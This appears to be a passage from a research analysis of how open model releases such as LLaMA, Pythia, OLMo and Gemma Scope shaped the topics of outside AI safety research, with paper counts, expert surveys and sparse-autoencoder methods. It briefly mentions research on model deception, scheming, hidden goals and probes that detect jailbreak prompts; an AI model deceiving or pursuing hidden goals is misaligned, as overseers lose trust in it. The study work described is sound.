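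The study also advised funders, who might otherwise pay for research that companies would do anyway. It identified three topics that may progress slowly without outside support: deliberately misaligned test models, multi-agent safety, and systems designed from the start to be safe. Funders who took this advice would draw researchers outside the labs away from the labs' topics. If that happened in the months after the study came out in September 2024, an analyst could mistake the shift for an effect of the Gemma Scope release that July.

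Research that companies withhold could also change the comparison. Delaney, Guest and Williams think companies are especially likely to keep robustness research private because it could help attackers, whereas interpretability research is fairly safe to publish. If companies had withheld ten robustness papers, that topic's true share would be 22% instead of 13%, and interpretability's would be 21% instead of 24%. *IAPS mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a forum post about the study, adds that counting papers doesn't account for their quality and can miss valuable work published in other forms.

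### Five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, compares companies and universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Washington.

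When a paper had authors from more than one institution, the team divided credit for it among the institutions by number of authors. A paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this method, the universities produced 438 safety papers and the companies 255. A language model then placed each paper in one of eight categories.

| Category | Examples of what it covers | Difference between the groups |
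|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Benchmarks, audits, tests of capabilities | A main focus of the companies |
| Alignment | Making models helpful and harmless, deception, reward hacking | A main focus of the companies |
| Ethics and bias | Unfair treatment of groups, structural inequality | Almost entirely academic |
| Privacy and security | Attacks on models, theft of weights, surveillance | Prominent at Google DeepMind |
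| Post-deployment risks and model traits | Persuasion, addictiveness, flattery, commercial misuse | A low priority at the companies |
| Policy and governance | Law, standards, disclosure | A low priority at the companies |
| Multi-agent and agentic safety | Autonomous systems and how they interact | Notably absent at the companies |
| Interpretability and transparency | Explaining how models reach their answers | No clear difference reported |

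The companies lead the universities in testing and alignment mostly when research is measured by citations. When Strauss and colleagues count papers instead, the lead largely disappears, except at Google DeepMind, which published more safety papers than any of the universities. Paper counts are the better guide to research agendas because they reflect how researchers divide their effort, while citations reflect whose research others build on.

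The groups differ most clearly in how much they publish on ethics and bias, and access to weights doesn't explain the difference. The companies can inspect their own models in full, yet they publish very little on the subject. Academics can study much of it from a model's replies alone, as the tests of implicit bias in GPT-4 and Llama 2 showed. A partly separate research community also works on the topic. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by their vocabulary and found that only 9.5% used terms from both safety and ethics.

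Company and university safety agendas look more alike when the comparison leaves out ethics, the category in which Strauss and colleagues found the two groups differ most. Delaney, Guest and Williams left out ethics by considering only large-scale misuse and accidents.

### Differences older than LLaMA

Company and university agendas differed well before the releases of 2023. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, analysed AI preprints posted up to August 2020. They grouped the papers into topics by their vocabulary and measured how varied each group's research was. One of their measures multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them:

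diversity = sum over pairs of topics of (share of topic A × share of topic B × distance between A and B)

Topics are close together if papers often combine them. A group that divides its research equally between two topics at a distance of 0.8 has a diversity of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.20. If 90% of its research were on one of them, its diversity would be about 0.07.

Klinger and colleagues drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers from each group, which kept the companies' smaller output from affecting the result. Research involving companies was less diverse on all three measures. It concentrated on language, computer vision and methods that need a lot of computing, while academics did relatively more on health, ethics and law. However, the study covered AI research in general, and two groups can each be narrow and still work on different things, so the results don't show how much their safety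 topics overlap.

It does show a problem with comparing companies to six famous universities, as Strauss and colleagues did. Four of the six (MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford) were among the institutions with the narrowest research, alongside Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single institutions were very uncertain. Less prominent universities may have agendas further from the companies', and they probably had less access to good models before a release. A sample that leaves them out could miss the researchers whom LLaMA affected most.

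The sample also has no independent groups. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, led 48 safety papers at the three conferences, the Canadian institute Mila led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which counts safety articles worldwide, ranks China's Tsinghua University as the fifth-largest producer.

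Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly little co-authorship between their two groups. The conference data suggests closer contact, since Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 safety papers, 65 of which were presumably led by other organisations. The difference may come from the samples, because a DeepMind researcher who mentors a MATS fellow would count as collaborating with outsiders in the conference data but not in a study of six universities. Staff can also influence outsiders' topics without co-authoring their papers. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new doctoral graduates in AI go straight into industry, and students who hope to join a lab have a reason to study what it studies.

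### Access to weights and access to usage data

Strauss and colleagues separately searched all 9,439 papers for terms connected with the risks of models already in use, in areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. About 6% of all the universities' generative AI papers and 4% of the companies' matched. Many of these matches were not about safety. For example, only 26% of the matching medical papers were about safety.

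The difference between the universities and the companies varied by topic. For every 1,000 generative AI papers, the universities published about 15 on misinformation and the companies about 5. The companies published about 16 on hallucinations and other errors and the universities about 8, perhaps because errors make a product worse. Each group published about 4 on behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery. None of those papers covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

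Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to publish evidence of harm that could scare off customers or help someone sue them. Universities don't have that problem, yet their share is only two percentage points higher, probably because they can't see how people use the models.

Weights determine how a model responds to an input, but they contain no record of what people ask it or what they do with the answers. Companies keep such usage data in conversation logs, reports of safety incidents and measures of how long customers stay. Open weights allowed researchers to measure flattery in Llama 2 and reduce it by altering activations. To learn whether flattery makes lonely teenagers spend more time with a chatbot, researchers would need to follow real conversations over weeks or months. Open weights may make such evidence harder to gather, because people who run a downloaded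 model at home don't have to send the developer any record of their conversations.

Outsiders can instead recruit volunteers or use the few collections of conversations that others have published, which Strauss and colleagues consider old or too heavily aggregated. Anthropic's Clio tool analyses conversations while protecting privacy, but it covers people who use the company's app, not businesses that use its models through an API.

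Strauss and colleagues propose that companies provide records for high-risk uses through a secure interface. Approved academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies would get some legal protection in return, as banks do when they report suspicious transactions.

Usage data might not be enough to start this research, since the companies already have it and publish even less. But if academics don't study a deployment topic because they lack this data, the gap is an access effect that releasing weights can't remove. Finding no growth in such research after LLaMA therefore wouldn't be evidence against the access explanation. These topics might instead serve as a comparison group for work that needs weights, because the release didn't remove their main obstacle.

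Safety research as a whole relies on evidence from models more than from people. In Silva's survey of ten conferences, 94% of safety papers used automated metrics, and only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. We would expect this from researchers who can get models but not usage data. Silva offers another explanation, that company safety frameworks determine which evaluations people build, and those evaluations shape which research others fund and publish.

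### Reading the counts around 2023

None of these comparisons is a before-and-after study of a release. Strauss and colleagues chart the companies' topics year by year and show a marked acceleration in alignment and testing. But they pool the universities' papers over the whole period, so readers can't calculate a difference-in-differences from the published results. Their eight categories also don't separate white-box work from the rest.

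Delaney, Guest and Williams have published their list of papers, so an analyst could divide it at LLaMA's release in February 2023. The list includes 19 interpretability papers over 31 months. If the labs published them at a steady rate, about nine would fall before the release and ten after, which is enough to detect only a very large change.

The conference data is more promising because the classifications, affiliations and code are public. An analyst could compare the topics of papers with and without a lab author each year. If lack of access had kept outsiders from studying interpretability and other white-box topics, the share of papers on those topics should grow more among papers without a lab author than among papers with one, starting with the first conferences whose deadlines fell after the release.

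Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness as the largest safety topic at the three conferences in 2023, but LLaMA could have affected only the papers at NeurIPS that year. The submission deadlines for ICLR, in September 2022, and ICML, in January 2023, came before its release. The first full year after the release was 2024, when safety papers rose from 101 to 370, though ChatGPT and GPT-4 could also account for that increase.

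The figures for earlier years are unreliable too. Silva classified more than half of safety papers in 2020 as interpretability and related work, whereas in the conference data adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022. The two projects covered different conferences and used different definitions. There were also few papers to classify, as the three conferences accepted only 26 safety papers in 2020 and 48 in 2022. An analyst could report that interpretability rose or fell after LLaMA, depending on which set of labels they used.

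The people writing safety papers also changed. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the LessWrong team tracked, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers outside the established safety community, whose own interests could account for a shift in topics. Philanthropic funding is also concentrated, with Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 120 papers and the next funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10.

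### Which topics experts consider promising

A count of papers can't show which topics are productive if researchers chose them partly for access, money or fashion. Expert opinion offers a separate measure. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists from universities, companies and civil society to rate 105 topics in AI reliability and security between December 2024 and March 2025. Each expert rated two statements about a topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

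- **Importance:** solving the topic's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The product of the two average ratings gives a topic's promise, with a maximum of 25. These topics came out on top:

| Topic | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
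|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Evaluations of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

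The ranking differs considerably from what researchers publish. Six of the ten most promising topics concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, the subject of about 2% of the conference papers. Research on interacting AI systems also scored well, but Delaney, Guest and Williams' sample contained no lab papers specifically on the safety of such systems. Experts considered some of the deeper work on understanding models, including mechanistic reasoning, highly important but not tractable with the available funding. Interpretability is nevertheless the largest topic at the conferences.

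This is weak evidence against the simplest productivity explanation. The survey asked about the value of an extra $10 million, which may help a neglected topic more than one that already attracts hundreds of researchers. Many evaluations are also missing from conferences because companies and government institutes often publish them as reports. A topic can also produce plenty of publishable findings without reducing the risk of a disaster. A doctoral student who needs three papers to graduate might therefore sensibly choose interpretability, even if they agree with every rating in the survey.

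The survey by O'Brien and colleagues was also small. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one topic. Only three people rated the importance of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "agree", the topic's promise score would have dropped from 20.22 to 18.78, below that of the fifth topic. The organisers also encouraged people to rate only topics they knew well, and specialists may overrate their own field.

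Even in a larger survey of this kind, experts' answers would depend partly on access to models. An expert who thinks $10 million would achieve little on a topic may be thinking of research groups that can't get a suitable model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidised access to frontier models to help the field. In a future survey, experts could rate each topic's tractability separately for researchers with a programming interface, with open weights, and with a lab's full access. A release should change what outsiders study in the topics that experts rate as much more tractable with open weights.

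## Pythia: models built outside the labs for studying training

Pythia differs from the Llama models in its record of training and in who built it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built the models for scientists to study, so they did not reflect a frontier lab's agenda, although EleutherAI had preferences of its own.

### Why EleutherAI trained large models

EleutherAI had explained its reasons a year earlier, when it published a model with 20 billion parameters. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that training such a model was often too expensive for small labs and independent researchers, and that the organisations that could afford it had far fewer people working mainly on ethics and alignment than on new capabilities. They expected a release to benefit mostly people with less money and equipment, because the most ambitious developers already had stronger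 models.

The team also listed alignment topics it hoped people would study with the model. The first was mechanistic interpretability, for which it cited research from Anthropic. Another was whether a model is easier to understand if it writes out an internal monologue. EleutherAI was independent of the labs but already shared some of their interests.

The 2022 release included a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps of training, so even before Pythia, outsiders could study how a large model develops, but they needed a lot of storage. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint takes up about 40 gigabytes, and the full set of 150 takes up about 6 terabytes. All 154 checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model would fit in about 22 gigabytes.

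### How Pythia lets researchers study training

Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on computers provided by Stability AI, a company best known for image generators. They trained each size twice, once on a public collection of English text called the Pile and once on a copy of it without near-duplicates. At each training step, a model processed 1,024 passages and its weights were adjusted to predict text better. All models trained on the same version of the data processed the same passages in the same order for 143,000 steps. The team saved each model's starting weights, ten copies from the first 512 steps and then one copy every 1,000 steps. Some models in Meta's OPT suite had only two such copies publicly available.

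A researcher can use this record to find out when a behaviour appeared and which data caused it:

1. Choose a test that gives the behaviour a score, such as how often the model prefers a stereotyped pronoun.
2. Run the test on successive checkpoints. Suppose the score jumps between steps 20,000 and 21,000.
3. Use EleutherAI's software to retrieve the roughly one million passages that the model read between those steps, and look for a likely cause.
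4. Restart training from step 20,000 with the suspect passages changed and everything else the same. If the jump disappears, those passages helped cause it.
5. Repeat the experiment with other sizes.

The first three steps can only suggest a cause, because many things change while a model trains. The fourth step isolates the effect of the data, though earlier passages may also have contributed to the jump. Without checkpoints and training data, researchers can run the test only on the finished model.

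Small models make this method affordable, but they don't show every behaviour. Biderman and colleagues tested whether the models did better on arithmetic and trivia questions when the relevant terms appeared more often in their training data. The link emerged only after about 65,000 steps, in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were poor at the tasks throughout training, so a group that could afford only those sizes would have had little to study.

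### An experiment on gender bias

Biderman and colleagues used the restart method to test whether pronouns in the training data affect gender bias. They restarted models of four sizes from a checkpoint 7% before the end of training and trained them on the same remaining text, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried changing the last 21%.

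They then tested the models on WinoBias, which measures whether a model associates occupations with the stereotyped gender. Every altered model gave fewer stereotyped answers than the original of the same size. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Performance on a general language test barely changed.

The two versions of each model differed only in the pronouns in the data used near the end of training, so the experiment is good evidence that late training data can change a bias. It doesn't show how the bias first arose. On a second test, CrowS-Pairs, scores fluctuated during training, and the team couldn't tell whether the bias was changing or the test was unreliable.

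### Later research with Pythia

Research on **memorisation** shows what other groups could add. Biderman and colleagues had concluded that a passage's place in the training order made little difference. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, studied the same models with difference-in-differences:

memorisation = (score on trained text after − before) − (score on unseen text after − before)

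The score is the log-probability the model assigns to a text. Suppose the score for a batch of passages rises by 0.5 after the model trains on them, while the score for text it never sees rises by 0.2 over the same period. The estimated memorisation is 0.3, because the model would probably have improved by 0.2 anyway. Lesci and colleagues, from Cambridge and ETH Zürich, found that a passage's position did affect how strongly the models memorised it, as did the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step.

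The two results may be compatible. Biderman and colleagues counted a passage as memorised only if the model, given 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), reproduced the next 32 exactly. A passage could leave a stronger trace without reaching that threshold. Outsiders could examine the disagreement because both teams had the same models and knew what data the models were trained on at each step.

A single training run can also be misleading, because chance affects the starting weights and the order of the data. For *PolyPythias* (2025), a team that included one of Pythia's original developers trained 45 more models, for a total of ten runs at each of five sizes. The team found that training was largely stable, with some exceptions. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) used the extra models to compare activations between pairs of runs at 29 points in training.

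Other groups have studied how circuits, parts of a network that work together on a task, form. A common example involves induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. Anthropic researchers reported in 2022 that these heads form abruptly during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) revisits that claim with models of about a billion parameters from Pythia and from OLMo, a later open project. Using both helps show whether the pattern depends on one developer's data and design.

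**Data attribution** is the study of which training passages produced a behaviour. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) set out to trace induction heads to particular passages, but the public checkpoints were too far apart to show when the heads formed. The researchers therefore retrained four small Pythia models with EleutherAI's published settings and saved copies more often around that time.

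The same passage can help a model learn at one stage of training and hinder it at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a small network that learned facts about animals and plants. Information about dogs helped the network learn about sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered that learning when it began to separate mammals from birds. An analysis of only the finished network would miss this reversal.

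Researchers have also used Pythia to follow features through training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does this with crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn a single set of features for several checkpoints. The paper uses Pythia for its many early checkpoints, OLMo for its longer training and BLOOM for its many languages.

Access to checkpoints lets outsiders study when a feature appears, but the answer can depend on their tool and the checkpoints they choose. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that about 24% of the features in a Pythia model seemed to appear early and then fade. When the researchers trained a new crosscoder on the same model without the earliest checkpoints, that proportion fell to 0.02%.

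The table compares these questions with earlier lab research and with what a closed model would have allowed.

| Question | Earlier research by lab staff | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does training on a passage make a model memorise it? | Anthropic and Meta staff studied memorisation during training in 2022, with models they did not release | Only a test of whether the finished model recites the passage |
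| Do results vary between training runs? | Google staff published 25 runs of BERT in 2021 | No |
| When do induction heads form? | Anthropic, 2022 | No |
| Which passages produced a behaviour? | Anthropic published a large study of attribution in 2023 | No |
| When do features appear in training? | Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024, to compare layers and models | No |

### Did Pythia lead outsiders away from the labs' topics?

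Someone who believes that access shapes what outsiders study could interpret this research as divergence. The labs keep their checkpoints and training data private, so outsiders couldn't study how the labs' models developed. EleutherAI then supplied a substitute, and outsiders took up questions about training. *Logic Before Language* (2026) similarly credits checkpoint collections such as Pythia and OLMo with enabling research on how abilities and internal structures change during training. That is a remark in a literature review rather than a measurement, but most of the research in the table probably couldn't have happened without such models.

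The main objection, also visible in the table, is that lab researchers had already worked on each question or a closely related one. According to Biderman and colleagues, earlier research connecting training with model size relied overwhelmingly on non-public models or checkpoints. If lab staff could study training and most outsiders couldn't, Pythia would have brought the two groups' topics closer together by widening access.

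Outsiders also used Pythia for research that didn't need its record of training. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained some of the first sparse autoencoders for language models on two of the smaller Pythia models. They needed a small model with open weights, and an older one such as GPT-2 might have worked. Anthropic published similar research on a small model of its own about three weeks later. A count of all papers that use Pythia would therefore mix interpretability research that also interested the labs with research that depended on the record of training.

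The papers' code could again help an analyst separate the two kinds of research, because it has to specify any earlier Pythia checkpoint it uses. If papers using several checkpoints or the training data grew faster than papers using only the finished models, the record of training would be the likelier cause.

Even then, people who chose Pythia may have wanted to study training all along. EleutherAI did, since Black and colleagues had said in 2022 that they hoped their checkpoints would encourage such research. Pythia is a poorer natural experiment than LLaMA in one respect, because some of the people who released it also wanted to use it. For groups that had no part in building Pythia, the release was closer to an outside event.

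Some groups could have trained small models themselves, as *Mechanistic Data Attribution* did. For them, Pythia saved work and provided a standard design, but it didn't open a topic they couldn't have studied before. Its effect should be larger for groups that needed models with billions of parameters and couldn't pay to train them. If those groups moved into research on training after the release while better-funded university groups changed little, that would favour the access explanation.

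Lab staff are an imperfect comparison group because they can also use models built outside the labs. Biderman and colleagues say that a 2022 memorisation study with several Google co-authors relied mainly on EleutherAI's older GPT-Neo models because there was no better public set. If Pythia also helped lab researchers publish on training, subtracting the increase in their papers from the increase in outsiders' papers would understate Pythia's effect.

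Nobody appears to have counted how much of each group's safety research was about training before and after Pythia's release. The individual papers best fit a limited version of the access explanation, in which Pythia let outsiders answer new questions within topics they already shared with the labs. A narrow count of safety papers would also miss much of this research, because it is about grammar or how networks work in general.

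### OLMo and the study of later training

Pythia's original models were not trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, so researchers can't use them to study how such behaviour develops. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit, has gone further with OLMo. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes how AI2 built on earlier open efforts, including BLOOM and Pythia. AI2 released the first OLMo models in February 2024 with their training data, code and checkpoints, then OLMo 2 in November 2024 and Olmo 3 in November 2025.

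The newer models also let outsiders study the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) took cases in which an early version of Olmo-3-7B-Think failed to follow instructions and examined the same cases in 12 later checkpoints. Eight came from training on example answers, one from training on preferences between answers, and three from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Training on example answers caused the largest changes in which parts of the prompt influenced the answer.

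A safety researcher could use the same checkpoints to find out when the model begins to refuse dangerous requests or flatter its users, then search the data from that stage of training for examples of the behaviour. This would partly address the complaint of Bucknall and Trager's interviewee, who couldn't tell whether a worrying behaviour came from the training data or from generalisation.

Outsiders also give up less quality than they once did by choosing a fully open model. AI2 reports in *Olmo 3* (2025) that its 32-billion-parameter base model came within a few points of strong open-weight models on math and coding tests. The smaller models are still limited. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), researchers disabled circuits in ten checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model with about a billion parameters to see whether its performance suffered. For most of training, the model did little better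 than chance on tasks such as addition, so disabling circuits could hardly make it worse.

OLMo could be a cleaner test than Pythia of whether missing training records hold safety researchers back. By the time it offered checkpoints from later stages of training, outsiders could already download capable chat models from Meta and Alibaba, so weights were no longer scarce. If outsiders then began to study how refusals form during training, while research on refusals in finished models grew no faster than before, the new records would be a likely cause. The comparison would have to account for similar releases, such as the one described in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which also includes checkpoints from every major stage of training.

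## Gemma Scope: interpretability tools supplied by a lab

Unlike Pythia, Gemma Scope came from inside a lab. The team that built it at Google DeepMind was already using the research method it supports. Anyone could already download the two larger Gemma 2 models, and Google released the smallest together with the tools. The release mainly made one way of studying such models much cheaper for outsiders. In March 2025, about eight months later, the same team published doubts about the method. Outsiders' response to those doubts is better evidence of why they choose their topics than their response to the free tools.

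### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of activations. A single activation is hard to interpret because it usually helps to represent many unrelated concepts. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to try to separate these concepts into features, ideally one per concept.

An SAE has an encoder, which gives each feature a strength, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the original activations from those strengths:

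f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations, f(x) is the list of feature strengths and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Training adjusts the numbers in W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the pattern of activations that one feature contributes. An SAE has many more features than x has activations, and the largest SAEs in Gemma Scope have about a million features.

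The function σ switches off weak features. Gemma Scope uses a version known as JumpReLU, which compares each feature's raw score z with a threshold θ. Every feature has its own threshold, which the SAE learns in training:

σ(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

Training looks for the settings that give the lowest loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error in the rebuilt activations. In the second, ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active features and λ is the penalty for each one. A higher λ produces an SAE that uses fewer features but copies the activations less accurately.

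Suppose a model had only two activations, with values (3.1, 4.2), and an SAE had three features that we could label "French", "dogs" and "legal language". Their patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder scores them 0.1, 0.2 and 5. If every threshold is 0.5, only "legal language" stays active, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. With λ at 0.1, the one active feature adds a penalty of 0.1, so the loss is 0.15. Keeping all three features would rebuild the activations perfectly but raise the loss to 0.3, so training favours the description with one feature.

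An SAE's features have no labels at first. To label them, researchers usually give a language model some texts on which a feature is strongly active and some on which it isn't, and ask what the first group has in common. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "Byzantine Empire" feature that is active on passages about the empire in English, French and Spanish.

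### What Google DeepMind released

The first suite has SAEs at three places in every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, but covers only three of the 46 layers in the 27-billion-parameter model. In its August 2024 paper on the suite, Google counts more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 including versions that use more or fewer features at once. Nearly all are for base models, which have not had chat training.

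Training Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of activations to disk.

Training a single SAE takes much less compute. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, the team could train an SAE with about 131,000 features on 4,096 tokens every 45 milliseconds. At that speed, the 8 billion tokens it used for an SAE of this size would take about a day. Storing the activations for one such SAE on the 9-billion-parameter model would take about 100 tebibytes, though a group could avoid this by generating them during training. A well-funded university group could probably train SAEs for a few layers, but not for all 42. Gemma Scope therefore mattered most to people who wanted to trace a computation through the whole model.

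The team said it released Gemma Scope because the cost of training a full suite of SAEs limited research outside industry. It also said that several earlier SAEs for modern models were trained on proprietary ones, which made it harder for others to build on the work. This reasoning is a form of the access explanation.

The paper also lists 25 open problems that the team hoped other people would work on.

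| Kind of problem | Number listed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding SAEs | 5 | Why does a broad feature in a small SAE split into narrower ones in a larger SAE? |
| Practical tasks, in fair comparisons with other methods | 4 | Can SAEs detect or fix jailbreaks? |
| Finding flaws in SAEs | 5 | Do SAEs find the concepts that the model really uses? |
| Tracing circuits | 3 | How does Gemma 2 2B add numbers? |
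| Older questions about how models work | 5 | What does fine-tuning change inside a model? |
| Improving SAEs | 3 | How can SAEs represent circular features efficiently? |

A student who took up any of these problems would move closer to the lab's interests, even if they hoped to prove that SAEs don't work, because the team had asked for that research too.

Ready-made tools can also change which topic researchers choose without changing their opinion of the method. Suppose a student expects an SAE project to take nine months, six of them spent training SAEs, and a project with another method to take six months. Once Google supplies the SAEs, the first project takes three months. The student may now choose it even if they think SAEs are no more promising than before. Convergence after this release is therefore weak evidence for the productivity explanation.

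### Uptake

No published count of Gemma Scope's users appears to exist. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* landing page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, doesn't track downloads and holds none of the tools. People can also explore the features on the website Neuronpedia without writing code, according to Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, so download counts would miss some users. Google DeepMind says that ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research, used the 2024 tools in its course material and would switch to Gemma Scope 2. Some students therefore learn interpretability with a lab's SAEs before they have settled on a topic.

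Some researchers apply the tools to safety questions. In its *Gemma Scope 2* announcement (2025), Google DeepMind credits the first suite with enabling research on hallucinations, secrets that a model knows, and training safer models. The linked papers on safer training and secrets date from July and October 2025, respectively, after the team had published its doubts. The company chose these examples, so they are better evidence of what the tools made possible than of how many outsiders used them.

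Other researchers have extended the method. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) proposes an SAE that adjusts to the complexity of the text, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduces another design. Both also came out after March 2025.

A third group of papers **criticized SAEs**, mostly by comparing them with simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Some classifiers used Gemma 2 9B's activations, and others used the features that an SAE extracted from them. The SAE features gave no consistent advantage, even when training examples were scarce or many labels were wrong. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers described these results as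 substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier.

Peng and colleagues also describe a study by Wu and colleagues, which used a list of 500 concepts and found that asking a model to mention a concept worked better than strengthening the matching SAE feature. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Paulo and Belrose, who reported in January 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that SAEs reveal the one true set of concepts inside a model.

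This criticism came partly from inside the lab. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* has five authors, two of whom belonged to the team that built Gemma Scope. An analyst who counted the paper as outsiders' work would be misclassifying a joint project.

### The experiment behind the lab's doubts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a practical test of whether probes could detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests that used jailbreaks. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, some with jailbreaks absent from the training set. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful question in capital letters.

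The team expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts because a probe that relied on a few clear concepts, such as danger or violence, should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

An ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations at one layer, had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. AUROC is the probability that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. A probe that used about 20 features fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of that gap.

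The problem arose partly because SAEs discard information. Linear probes trained on activations reconstructed by an SAE scored only 0.0018 lower on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. If these figures use the same scale as before, the score on unfamiliar prompts fell from 0.999 to about 0.95. Fine-tuning the SAE reduced this drop to 0.039.

SAEs did help the team find a mistake in its data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a feature that appeared to represent question marks was one of the best at separating the two kinds of prompt. The researchers corrected such differences before the final comparison, which presumably improved the linear probes too. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar errors without SAEs.

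The team then lowered the priority of basic SAE research. It planned to study differences between models, test cases in which a model is trained to deceive, and models that reason before answering. It suspected that the field had invested somewhat too much in SAEs, but it didn't call them useless or tell everyone to stop working on them.

This experiment was only one of the reasons. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the team's post, gave others in an exchange that Marks copied into the comments. He said that SAEs had failed several practical tests and had many other flaws, and that their few successes on practical tasks seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. The team changed its priorities in response to the evidence, as the productivity explanation predicts.

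### More tools from a less enthusiastic lab

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. The suite includes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the Gemma 3 models, as well as transcoders, which approximate what one component of a model computes rather than reconstructing its activations. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data to make the suite, roughly five times as much as for the first one. DeepMind repeated that it had lowered the priority of basic research on such tools, but hoped others would find them useful.

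The accompanying list of open problems had changed. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were "less excited" about new SAE designs, and their list has no section on improving SAEs. The section on practical uses grew from four problems to seven. New suggestions include explaining hallucinations and checking whether a model is pursuing hidden goals.

Yet the new suite benefited from the kind of research the team had stepped back from. The designers used Matryoshka training to reduce feature absorption, a flaw in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one already covers the case. For example, an "animal" feature might stay inactive on a text about dogs. In March, Smith and colleagues had called Matryoshka SAEs a small change that brought substantial progress. A researcher who kept working on SAE design could reasonably cite this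 as evidence that such work was still useful.

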